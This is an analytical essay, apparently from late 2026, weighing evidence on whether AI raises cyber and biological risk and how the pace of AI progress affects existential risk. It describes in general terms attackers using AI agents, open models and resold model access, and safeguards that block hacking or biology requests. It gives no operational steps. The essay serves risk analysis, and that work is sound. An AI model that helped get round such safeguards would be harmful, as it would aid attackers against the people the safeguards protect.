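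Epoch AI had no good test of how well models find software flaws, so it counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations published. The count was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

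Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, went further and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Nobody has published a comparison on equal budgets that would settle this. The question matters for forecasting because, if money explains most of the increase, attackers can find flaws on a large scale with an ordinary model and enough money to run it.

### Far fewer flaws repaired

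Anthropic also used Claude to search for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the company's count as of 22 May. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew that 97 of them (6 per cent) had been fixed.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low share of repairs. Most of the reports were recent, and people who find flaws customarily give maintainers 90 days before publishing details. Some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably undercounting repairs. Maintainers were also so overloaded that some had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

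Anthropic (2026) published newer figures on 2 November. By then, Claude had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 per cent of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws, nearly two-thirds of them without an outside check, and knew that 629 had been repaired. The share of reported flaws known to be repaired had doubled to 12 per cent, but the number without a known repair had grown from 1,499 to 4,458.

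Delay alone probably doesn't explain this. By November all 1,596 early reports were at least 164 days old, well past the usual 90. Even if all 629 repairs had gone to those reports, only 39 per cent of them would have had a repair. The share would reach half only if Anthropic had missed about 170 repairs, or if more than a fifth of the early reports were duplicates or false alarms. Both are possible, but the 39 per cent figure is already generous because some of the repairs must have gone to later reports.

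The security company VulnCheck takes a harsher view in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counting only 217 repairs in the ledger where Anthropic lists individual flaws. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added 11,813 possible flaws, while the ledger gained 15 repairs. The total of 217 is probably too low, since VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, but on either count repairs are far behind the number of possible flaws.

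VulnCheck also noted that duplicates in the ledger had jumped from 2 to 1,670, and took this as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. This seems to be a misreading, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. The jump therefore shows that Claude had found many of the same flaws twice.

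The bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking and repairing them. Anthropic wrote in *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it didn't have enough people to validate what its models found. It now offers free scans to projects that ask for them, which leaves more of the checking to maintainers. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers received 34 such reports. They rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and hadn't yet assessed the other nine. The outside firms confirmed a much higher share, 94 per cent, but they also count real bugs that a maintainer sees no need to fix, and curl is one of the most thoroughly inspected programs in the world.

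Organisations that own their code repair it much faster. Businesses using another Anthropic tool fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Mozilla fixed its 271 while it was still testing Mythos Preview. AI can also help these organisations write repairs, although The Hacker News notes that AI-written repairs sometimes introduce new flaws. No comparable figures exist for the last step, installation. Anthropic's figure of 629 repairs covers those that maintainers have released, and some users may not have installed them.

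### When finding more flaws helps attackers

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula for software flaws assumes that defenders repair every flaw they find. As an illustration of what happens when they don't, suppose a program has ten flaws, both sides search with effort x, and defenders repair only a share p of what they find. The number of usable flaws the attacker can expect to hold is then:

E[S] = x × (10 − px) / 10

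The attacker and the defender each find x of the 10 flaws. The defender repairs px of the flaws it finds, so the share of all flaws that attackers can still exploit is (10 − px)/10.

| Effort on each side | p = 1 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 8.8 |

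The attacker's total peaks at an effort of 5/p, where p is the share of the flaws they find that defenders repair. In the original formula p is 1, so the peak is at 5. If defenders repair half, the peak is at 10, when both sides have already found every flaw. If they repair less than half, more discovery helps the attacker until every flaw has been found.

Firefox belongs near the p = 1 column because its developers fixed the flaws they found. The open-source projects on Anthropic's list are closer to the last column, and 12 per cent may overstate their p, because it counts only the flaws Anthropic has reported. Maintainers have repaired under 2 per cent of all the flaws Claude has found. p falls further because some users don't install the repairs. If maintainers repair 60 per cent of the flaws and 70 per cent of users install the repairs, the average user is protected against only 42 per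 cent of the flaws.

The formula describes a single moment, and p can rise over time. A project that has repaired 12 per cent of its flaws by November may have repaired 80 per cent by the following summer, in which case the attacker's advantage is temporary. Anthropic expects something like this, and described 2026 as a risky interim period until developers use the same models to catch flaws in new code before releasing it.

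The illustration also assumes that attackers search as hard as defenders, which Project Glasswing was an attempt to prevent. If defenders raise their effort from 2 to 10 while attackers stay at 2, the attacker's total falls whatever p is. It falls only from 1.95 to 1.76 when p is 0.12, but it falls to zero when p is 1. If attackers then raise their effort to 10 too, they can expect 8.8 usable flaws when p is 0.12 and none when p is 1. A head start in finding flaws therefore helps little unless defenders repair them before it ends, and Anthropic expected other companies to have equally capable models soon.

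### Attackers mostly used old weaknesses

For most of 2026, attacks did not increase as much as discoveries of software flaws. Martin (2026) wrote on 22 September in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, without a comparable rise in attacks so far.

The NCSC then reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks beginning in September. Attackers were using software designed for authorised security testing. Its AI agents find weaknesses and exploit them with little human direction. Attackers reportedly used one of these tools to breach the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it, as Martin reported. Johnson (2026) found in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that security companies were also seeing a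 rise.

These attacks had little to do with the flaws that Project Glasswing was finding. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses involved was new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. AI agents took minutes to find things like forgotten access keys, which might once have gone unnoticed for years. Similarly, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests over the summer, they mostly used basic methods such as reusing exposed login details.

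Attackers' clearest real-world gain in 2026 was in reaching targets, while defenders' most publicised work was in finding unknown flaws. A company that installed every patch from Glasswing but left an old key exposed would still have been an easy victim. The backlog of unpatched flaws is more a future danger than an explanation of the autumn's attacks.

VulnCheck's figures support this. Of the 442 published flaws whose discovery it traced to Anthropic, attackers had exploited only two by November. VulnCheck took this as evidence against the more alarming claims about Mythos, but the number could be low because the flaws are hard to exploit, attackers had easier ways in, or users installed the fixes in time. The count also leaves out flaws that Anthropic has found but not yet published, which are the most likely to lack a fix.

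Attackers also seem to have used weaker AI than defenders had. The NCSC attributed much of the rise to cheap open models and illegally resold access to commercial ones. Developers restrict what unvetted users can do with their best models. The Hacker News reports that in a test of 50 hacking tasks, Anthropic's safeguards blocked Claude Opus 5.5 on every task for ordinary users and on none for approved security testers, for whom the model completed 34. The safeguards worked well in this test, but they cannot restrict open models.

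There is less sign that AI helped with the last step, getting paid, since the share of GuidePoint's ransomware clients who paid had fallen.

David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explained why defenders can't automate as freely as attackers. An AI running an attack can check whether it worked, and the attacker loses little if it fails. Defensive work often has no clear sign of success, and a mistake can shut down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve each action and take responsibility for it. This argument is persuasive for installing patches and responding to intruders. It applies much less to searching one's own code for flaws, which is where defenders used AI most in 2026, because a defender can test whether a flaw is real without touching a live system.

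The AI tools also try everything, which makes them noisy and easy for defenders to detect, but the NCSC warned that future versions might be stealthier. The models are improving too. In the spring, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), described Mythos Preview as a step up from earlier models, especially in simulated multi-stage attacks. Quinn reported that AISI could not yet determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. On 1 December, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models solved the hardest test network AISI had built, which had no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC responded by advising organisations to expose less to the internet and to install security patches within hours. If attackers get models like these, the view that good practice stops nearly all attacks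 will need to be tested again.

### How the forecasts did

Forecasts that relied on one short causal step did well. The Record reported that by late May the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of software updates in response to newly found flaws. The wave came over the summer. In May, Anthropic correctly predicted that many more repairs would soon arrive. The number of repairs rose more than sixfold, but the company was also reporting new flaws much faster than maintainers could fix them.

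Broader forecasts are harder to score. In June, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, predicted in *The AI shift in cyber risk* that AI would fundamentally transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "The timeline is not years, it is months." Six months later, attacks were faster and cheaper, and software makers were issuing more fixes than ever. Whether that is a fundamental transformation depends on what the agencies meant, and they deserve little credit for a forecast too vague to be clearly wrong.

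Chismon's forecast was more specific. On 21 September he predicted that AI-enabled attacks would grow because automated defences couldn't keep pace, and two months later the NCSC reported growth. But the NCSC said the rise had begun in September, so he may have been describing something already under way. He also co-wrote the post that announced the rise, and it would be better for someone else to judge whether his forecast was right.

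The NCSC's earlier forecasts have been fairly accurate. In January 2024 its analysts expected the threat up to 2025 to come from improvements to existing methods, and that was still largely true in late 2026. Their later assessment predicted a divide by 2027 between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that don't. The autumn attacks fit this prediction, since they mostly hit organisations that had neglected basic security, but the NCSC hasn't published figures comparing the two groups.

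On the sceptical side, VulnCheck was right that attackers had barely used the flaws from Glasswing. That did not rule out AI making attacks worse in other ways, and about two weeks later the NCSC reported a rise by a different route. The NCSC named open models as a cause, which counts against the low rating that Kapoor and colleagues gave them, but only partly, because that rating concerned searches for software flaws and the attackers of 2026 were mostly exploiting carelessness. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, had made an alarmed video about Mythos within days of its announcement. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, a later response to critics who pointed to less impressive test results, he put the odds that he and others had overstated its abilities at 50/50.

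Both of the familiar general rules were partly right. AI made attacks cheaper, and attackers used it more. Defenders also got AI and used it to find enormous numbers of flaws. But nothing in either rule indicated that attackers and defenders would work on different weaknesses, or that fixing flaws would take so much longer than finding them.

### Effects that may not be due to AI

The NCSC reported a rise in attacks that used AI, but this doesn't show how many attacks happened because of AI. If a gang carried out 100 attacks by hand last year and 110 this year, 60 of them with AI, its AI-assisted attacks rose by 60 but its total rose by only 10, and some of those 10 might have happened anyway. The agency described a "marked rise" without giving a figure for total attacks, so outsiders can't calculate the change in the total. Some of the rise may also reflect better detection, since the tools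 produce conspicuous activity and investigators now know to look for it. Security companies saw a rise too, which makes it unlikely that the NCSC was simply receiving more reports, but their counts could have the same weakness.

The record number of ransomware victims in the third quarter is even harder to attribute to AI. Claimed attacks had already grown by half in 2025, before Mythos Preview existed, and most of the quarter came before the rise that the NCSC described.

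The main benefit to defenders can't be observed, because nobody can count the attacks that would have used the 271 Firefox flaws if Mozilla hadn't fixed them. Prevented losses are occasionally visible, as when Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, but a list of such cases would miss most of what repairs achieve. In October, Anthropic (2026) itself judged that Project Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

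On this evidence, AI probably raised the risk in 2026 for organisations with weak security. For organisations with good security, it is still unclear whether AI raised or lowered the risk overall. Insurers could test this, because many record both their clients' security practices and their claims. If the NCSC is right about what stops these attacks, claims since September should have risen mainly among clients that lacked precautions such as multi-factor logins and prompt updates. If claims rose equally among clients with and without these precautions, either the precautions work less well than the NCSC believes or something other than AI drove the increase.

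## Does AI make biological attacks more likely?

Biological attacks are so rare that a few years of records couldn't reveal even a doubling of the rate. People therefore often argue from general rules. One rule is that AI gives ordinary people a virologist's expertise, which makes attacks more likely. The opposing rule is that AI changes little because information was never the barrier, since the science has been in textbooks and journals for decades.

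Each rule depends on a different assumption about what stops would-be attackers. If they fail mainly because they don't know what to do, then an AI that patiently gives expert tutoring to anyone with a phone is dangerous. If they fail because they can't get materials or do the laboratory work, the AI adds much less danger. Both rules can also be right about different people, since a trained biologist may lack one piece of specialised knowledge while a novice lacks nearly everything.

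### The steps and the evidence for each

In broad terms, an attacker needs a motive, knowledge, materials and practical skill, and then has to release the agent. The harm also depends on the public-health response. Different kinds of evidence are relevant to each step.

| Step | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Past attacks and uncovered plots | Abandoned and secret plans go uncounted |
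| Knowledge | Written tests and planning trials | A good plan can still fail in practice |
| Materials | Checks on how suppliers vet customers | Suppliers and rules vary between countries |
| Practical skill | Trials in real laboratories | Volunteers get equipment and needn't hide |
| Release | A few historical cases | Governments keep many details secret |
| Response | Past epidemics and vaccine trials | A deliberate outbreak may start differently |

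Research on AI and biological attacks has focused more on knowledge and practical skill than on motive, although a lack of motive may be the main reason such attacks have been rare. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences in 2022 alone, so many people have basic laboratory skills, but almost none of them attack anyone.

A shortage of motive keeps the number of capable attackers small, but AI could still multiply that number. Suppose 1,000 people in the world want to start an epidemic, 1 person in 500 has the skill, and motive and skill are unrelated. Two people then have both. If AI raised the share with the skill to 1 in 100, ten people would have both, even though nobody's motives had changed.

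### From written tests to planning

AI does best on written tests, which are the evidence furthest from a real attack. METR (2026), a group that tests AI systems, recounts that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) described OpenAI's current flagship as highly capable in biology, but not a distinct step beyond earlier models. Written tests were reassuring when AI did worse than experts. Now that it does better, the scores can't rule out danger, but they can't establish it either, because they measure what the AI knows rather than what a person could do with its help.

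Some studies measure how well people perform with AI. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites one in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Britain's AISI found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory procedure for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

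Small trials in 2023 and 2024 mostly found little benefit from AI in planning an attack, but they used models that are now obsolete. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of that model, reports a more recent trial in which plans made with the model had an average of 4.3 critical failures, down from 6.6 with an earlier Claude model. Experts who tried to get dangerous help from Mythos Preview gave it a median rating of 2 out of 4 for uplift, and none gave it the highest rating.

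That improvement is hard to interpret. If one critical failure is enough to ruin a plan, a plan with four is as useless as a plan with seven. But some plans can have no critical failures even when the average is high, and the average doesn't show how many do. If failures were scattered among the plans at random, the share with none would have risen from about 0.14 per cent to 1.4 per cent, a tenfold increase. Failures probably aren't scattered like that, but the illustration shows why the number of plans without critical failures would be more informative than the average number of failures.

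### Novices in a real laboratory

The closest evidence comes from *wet labs*, where people handle real cells and chemicals. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a small pilot with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done such work. Its premise was that a lack of skill often holds an untrained person back more than a lack of knowledge does.

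The non-profit Active Site then ran a much larger randomised trial, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It involved 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, who had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous answers turned off. Participants worked alone on five tasks, three of which were the core of a process for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one.

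Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This is a *null result*, meaning the researchers couldn't distinguish the difference from chance. The AI group did better at growing human cells, where 69 per cent succeeded against 55 per cent, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages they tracked. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it.

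This result differs strikingly from that of the computer-based study, even though both studies used models of about the same generation. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Was practical skill the bottleneck?

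A lack of *tacit knowledge*, know-how that is hard to write down, such as recognising by eye when cells are unhealthy, explains only part of the result. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the AI group's transcripts and notebooks for one core task, which began with a design choice that people could make on a computer.

Of the 29 people who took a workable design into the laboratory, 12 completed the task, a success rate of 41 per cent at the practical stage. The trial recorded 56 people as having made the right choice, but many of them had requested several options, including the right one, and then used a wrong one. Counting all 56 lowers the rate to 21 per cent and wrongly suggests that poor laboratory skills stopped the other 44.

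The AI models had often given wrong advice about the design, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. If all 60 people who started the task had used a workable design and 41 per cent had succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose a workable design may also have been better in the laboratory, and it covers only one of the three core tasks. Still, some of the difficulty that seemed to come from a lack of practical skill came from bad advice, which is much easier for developers to fix.

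In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people make the skill barrier look higher than it is by grouping easy and hard skills under one name. A novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They consider expert judgement a real barrier and basic inexperience a weak one.

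The trial gives this argument some support. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells within eight weeks, although experts had expected this to be hard without a mentor. But only about one person in 15 completed the three core tasks, even with a stocked laboratory and no need for secrecy. A real attacker, unlike the participants, would have to obtain materials, set up equipment and join the tasks into one continuous process, but could also take longer than eight weeks.

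Automation could eventually make manual skill less important, because an attacker with access to a robotic laboratory might not need it. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test of how much laboratory work GPT-6.2 Astra could do by itself, using harmless organisms in a simulation. But the owner of a robotic laboratory can check who uses it and for what, so access could become the new bottleneck.

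### What the null result shows about current models

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn novices into competent virologists within eight weeks, and that high scores on written tests don't translate directly into laboratory success. It is weaker evidence that AI gave no help, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

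The trial is even weaker evidence about the models of December 2026, which are more than a year newer and give better advice on at least one step where the old ones failed. People have also had another year to learn how to use AI, and 40 per cent of the trial's AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to ask what was wrong. A repeat of the trial might still not find a large effect, because the remaining practical barriers could stop most novices.

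Forecasters treated the result as mildly reassuring. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would finish. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, at 30 and 40 per cent.

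The same people estimated the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After they learned the results, their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25 per cent of the AI group and 5 per cent of the internet group finished, they gave a median of 0.7 per cent. The imagined fivefold uplift in the laboratory only about doubled their original estimate of the risk. This makes sense if a lack of motive or materials, or the difficulty of release, would still prevent most attacks, and if some outbreaks would be accidents not involving novices.

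These forecasts are guesses about something nobody can measure, and the middle half of the original ones ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent. But they are more useful than either general rule, because someone who disagrees can ask which step the forecasters got wrong.

The trial also tested only novices, who have the most to learn. A team of trained biologists already has the practical skills and can recognise bad advice, so a missing piece of knowledge is more likely to be its main obstacle. METR notes that trials with expert teams would be much harder to run. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In September the company reported five worrying uses of Claude in biology, and the users were scientists, according to Gounder (2026) in *Anthropic report*.

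On balance, current AI without safeguards probably makes a biological attack more likely, mainly by helping people who already have some training. The size of the increase is unknown, and the likelihood was low to begin with.

### Safeguards before proof

AI developers acted before laboratory trials had settled the question. Anthropic reported in its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 that it couldn't rule out meaningful help with biological weapons, and it released the model under stricter safeguards. Bengio and colleagues describe several other developers doing the same that year. Being unable to rule out such help is a much lower standard than having shown it, and Active Site's result a few months later suggests that novices would have gained little from those models.

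The main argument for acting early is that the evidence arrives too late. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run. Four new frontier models came out during its eight weeks of laboratory work. Safeguards also take months to build. METR therefore recommends starting to develop them before a trial shows a need, and treats when they must work reliably as a separate question. A company can tighten or loosen the safeguards after each new trial, unless the model is open.

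But precautions also have drawbacks. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users of Claude Fable 5 to a weaker model. Most people who ask about viruses are students, doctors and researchers, some of whom work on vaccines, so a filter that blocks too much can slow defensive research. The safeguards are also voluntary, and a determined attacker can turn to an open model or a less careful company. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

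If AI raised the yearly chance of a $1 trillion outbreak from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, the expected damage would rise by $4 billion a year. Safeguards that prevented half of this would be worth $2 billion a year. If there were only a 1 in 10 chance that AI had this effect, they would still be worth $200 million a year. This estimate is rough, and the true figure could be far higher or lower because the forecasts varied so widely. But $200 million a year is enough to justify safeguards on the most capable models without proof of uplift, provided that the loss to legitimate research is smaller. Developers could reduce that loss by giving vetted biologists fuller access, as Anthropic already does for approved security testers.

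### When would the AI vaccine arrive?

Better defence mostly reduces the harm from an attack, though it might also discourage attackers who expect to fail. People who say "AI will make the vaccine" are usually thinking of its design. But anyone who argues that information isn't the bottleneck for attackers, because laboratory work is slow and difficult, should apply the same argument to vaccines.

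Covid-19 shows that design can account for very little of the delay in getting a vaccine to people. Chinese scientists released the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and its partners at the US National Institutes of Health had settled on a vaccine design by 13 January. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 342 days after the sequence's release. By then, more than 1.6 million people had died of Covid-19 worldwide. An AI that produced the same design instantly would have saved two days. Researchers spent most of the remaining time testing the vaccine on people and preparing to make it in bulk, and most of the world waited until well into 2021 or longer for doses.

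AI might save more time against an unfamiliar virus, since Moderna's quick design relied on years of earlier research into coronaviruses. It could also help choose better vaccine candidates, so that fewer fail in trials. But a trial still has to last long enough to show whether the vaccine protects people, factories need equipment and staff, and health services have to deliver the doses to people willing to take them.

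AI can help most before an outbreak. Cara (2026) reports in *Researchers Are Using AI to Create Vaccines—and It's Working* that a vaccine designed with AI at the University of Cambridge had passed its first human trial. It appeared safe and produced an immune response to several coronaviruses. The researchers hope to use the same approach against flu and Ebola. Such an early trial doesn't show that a vaccine prevents disease, so larger trials are needed. If they succeed, governments could stockpile a broad vaccine, but it would protect only against the virus families it covers.

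Detection can improve sooner, because much of the work is analysing data that hospitals and laboratories already collect. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina says AI is changing how people build systems to watch for outbreaks. If infections double every week, an outbreak noticed three weeks earlier is an eighth of the size. That advantage disappears if officials then spend three weeks deciding what to do, and AI can't detect anything where nobody collects samples.

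A forecast that AI will protect people from an engineered disease therefore needs to include dates for testing, manufacture and delivery as well as design. Suppose AI and better planning together halved the 342 days that the Covid-19 vaccine took. The first doses would be ready on day 171, too late for the first wave of an outbreak that peaked on day 120.

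## Does faster AI progress raise or lower total risk?

Faster AI progress could bring forward both engineered diseases and the vaccines against them. People often judge the overall pace of AI by a general rule. Some say new technology brings new dangers, so the world should slow down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972) as an early example. Others say advanced AI would end the other dangers, so the world should hurry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a sceptic who wants to leave most problems to an aligned superintelligence, an AI that is far more capable than people and reliably does what they intend. Still others say AI speeds up safety research too, so the pace makes no difference.

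### State risk and step risk

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. *State risk* builds up with time spent in a dangerous condition, such as living in a world with nuclear weapons. *Step risk*, or transition risk, comes from making a change, such as switching on the first superintelligence. Waiting adds to state risk, but it can reduce step risk if people use the time to prepare.

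If the yearly risk is constant, the chance of surviving for T years is:

S(T) = e^(−δT)

δ is the yearly risk and e is about 2.718. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of survival is 98.0 per cent over 20 years, 90.5 per cent over a century and 37 per cent over a thousand years.

Suppose that launching a superintelligence today carries a 5 per cent risk of human extinction, and that 20 years of safety work would cut this to 3 per cent. Other dangers add 0.1 per cent a year until a successful launch ends them. Launching now gives a 95.0 per cent chance of survival, while waiting gives 0.97 × e^(−0.001 × 20), or 95.1 per cent. If the other dangers add 0.2 per cent a year instead, waiting gives 93.2 per cent, so launching now is safer.

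The two options are equally safe when the yearly risk is about 0.104 per cent, and nobody can estimate the risk that precisely. Even the middle half of the biosecurity forecasters' estimates for a single kind of outbreak differed by a factor of 200.

The example also assumes that AI removes all the other risk. If AI removes only half of a 0.2 per cent yearly risk, going ahead now gives a 93.1 per cent chance of surviving the 20 years and waiting gives 93.2 per cent, so waiting is slightly safer again. The comparison therefore depends on how much AI would reduce the other dangers, as well as on whether it would reduce them.

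McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, reached the general form of this result, that delay tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with the sum of the other risks. But waiting doesn't automatically make AI's launch safer. McAleese warns that it could create a *hardware overhang*, in which computing power accumulates during the delay and AI then advances suddenly.

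### Getting through the dangerous period quickly

Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply similar reasoning to technology in general. In their simplest model, the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare) depends only on how advanced technology is. Suppose the world must pass through a stage of development with a risk of 0.5 per cent a year. The chance of survival is 81.9 per cent if this stage takes 40 years and 90.5 per cent if it takes 20. If progress stopped halfway through, the risk would continue indefinitely, and a catastrophe would eventually be certain.

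This model gives no reason to expect later technology to be safer, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a government that can give up some consumption to reduce risk. As people get richer, extra spending matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they pay for more safety. Risk first rises and then falls, a pattern the two economists call an *existential risk Kuznets curve*, after a similar one in pollution. In their simulation, which assumes a risk today of about 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

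These results hold only if all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which dangerous technology accelerates while protective tools and policies improve on a fixed schedule, and the chance of survival falls to zero. The situation with software flaws in 2026 looks more like the counterexample, because AI sped up finding flaws much more than repairing them. Supporters of *differential technological development*, a term Nielsen (2024) traces to a 2002 paper by Bostrom, want to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones instead of changing the overall pace.

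The results also change if the danger comes from making discoveries rather than from having them. Suppose that doubling the pace of discovery multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ. The same discoveries then take half as long, so the total risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ − 1). When ζ is 1, the pace doesn't affect the total risk. When ζ is 2, doubling the pace doubles the total risk, and when ζ is 0.5, it cuts the risk by 29 per cent. For AI, ζ could well be above 1, since developers in a hurry have less time to learn from one system before they build the next, but nobody has measured it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the effect of speed on this kind of risk is ambiguous, though a good policy response makes speed more likely to lower the risk.

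Aschenbrenner published an earlier version of the model in 2020, and some of the objections to it still apply. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argued that states build dangerous technology because they fear their rivals, and that getting richer doesn't change this. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* doubted that faster growth helps if risk peaks very high, as it may with AI, and suggested spending a larger share of income on safety without changing the growth rate. The rivalry objection seems more serious, because the Kuznets curve depends on somebody being able to choose safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad enough policy could reverse their conclusion.

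In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. But a rate above zero can still be lower than today's. If the safest rate were 1 per cent a year and the world were growing at 3 per cent, slowing down would reduce the risk even though stopping would increase it. Two popular accounts omit this distinction and turn a model with stated conditions back into a general rule. *AI acceleration*, in the newsletter Faster, please!, discusses the 2024 version and ends by telling policymakers that "Slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all." 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) advises executives to outrun risk rather than wait for it to pass.

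### How much risk is growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts from the assumption that AI adds to the risk of extinction and asks how much of that risk faster growth would justify. In the main example, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year. People should keep using it as long as:

v < g / δ

g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States v is about 6, because people value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume around $40,000.

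If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, g/δ is 10, so people should continue until they are rich enough for v to reach 10. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, this takes 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and there is a one in three chance that everyone dies. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, g/δ is 5, which is below the current v of 6, so they should stop immediately.

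The answer is just as sensitive to how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under the standard assumption that it loses value faster, people facing the 1 per cent risk should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 per cent chance of extinction. In a second model, where AI is a single gamble, the same assumption makes a risk of up to 4.9 per cent acceptable. If AI also halved the ordinary death rate, the maximum acceptable risk would rise to 29 per cent, because rich people value a longer life much more than extra spending.

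Jones's model left out the options of delaying AI until it is safer and paying for safety research. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025 Houlden found an error in the code, and the corrected version showed that pausing was best in some cases that the original had missed. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) found that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on safety was justified in most of the scenarios considered, even without counting future generations.

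### Counting the people who die while waiting

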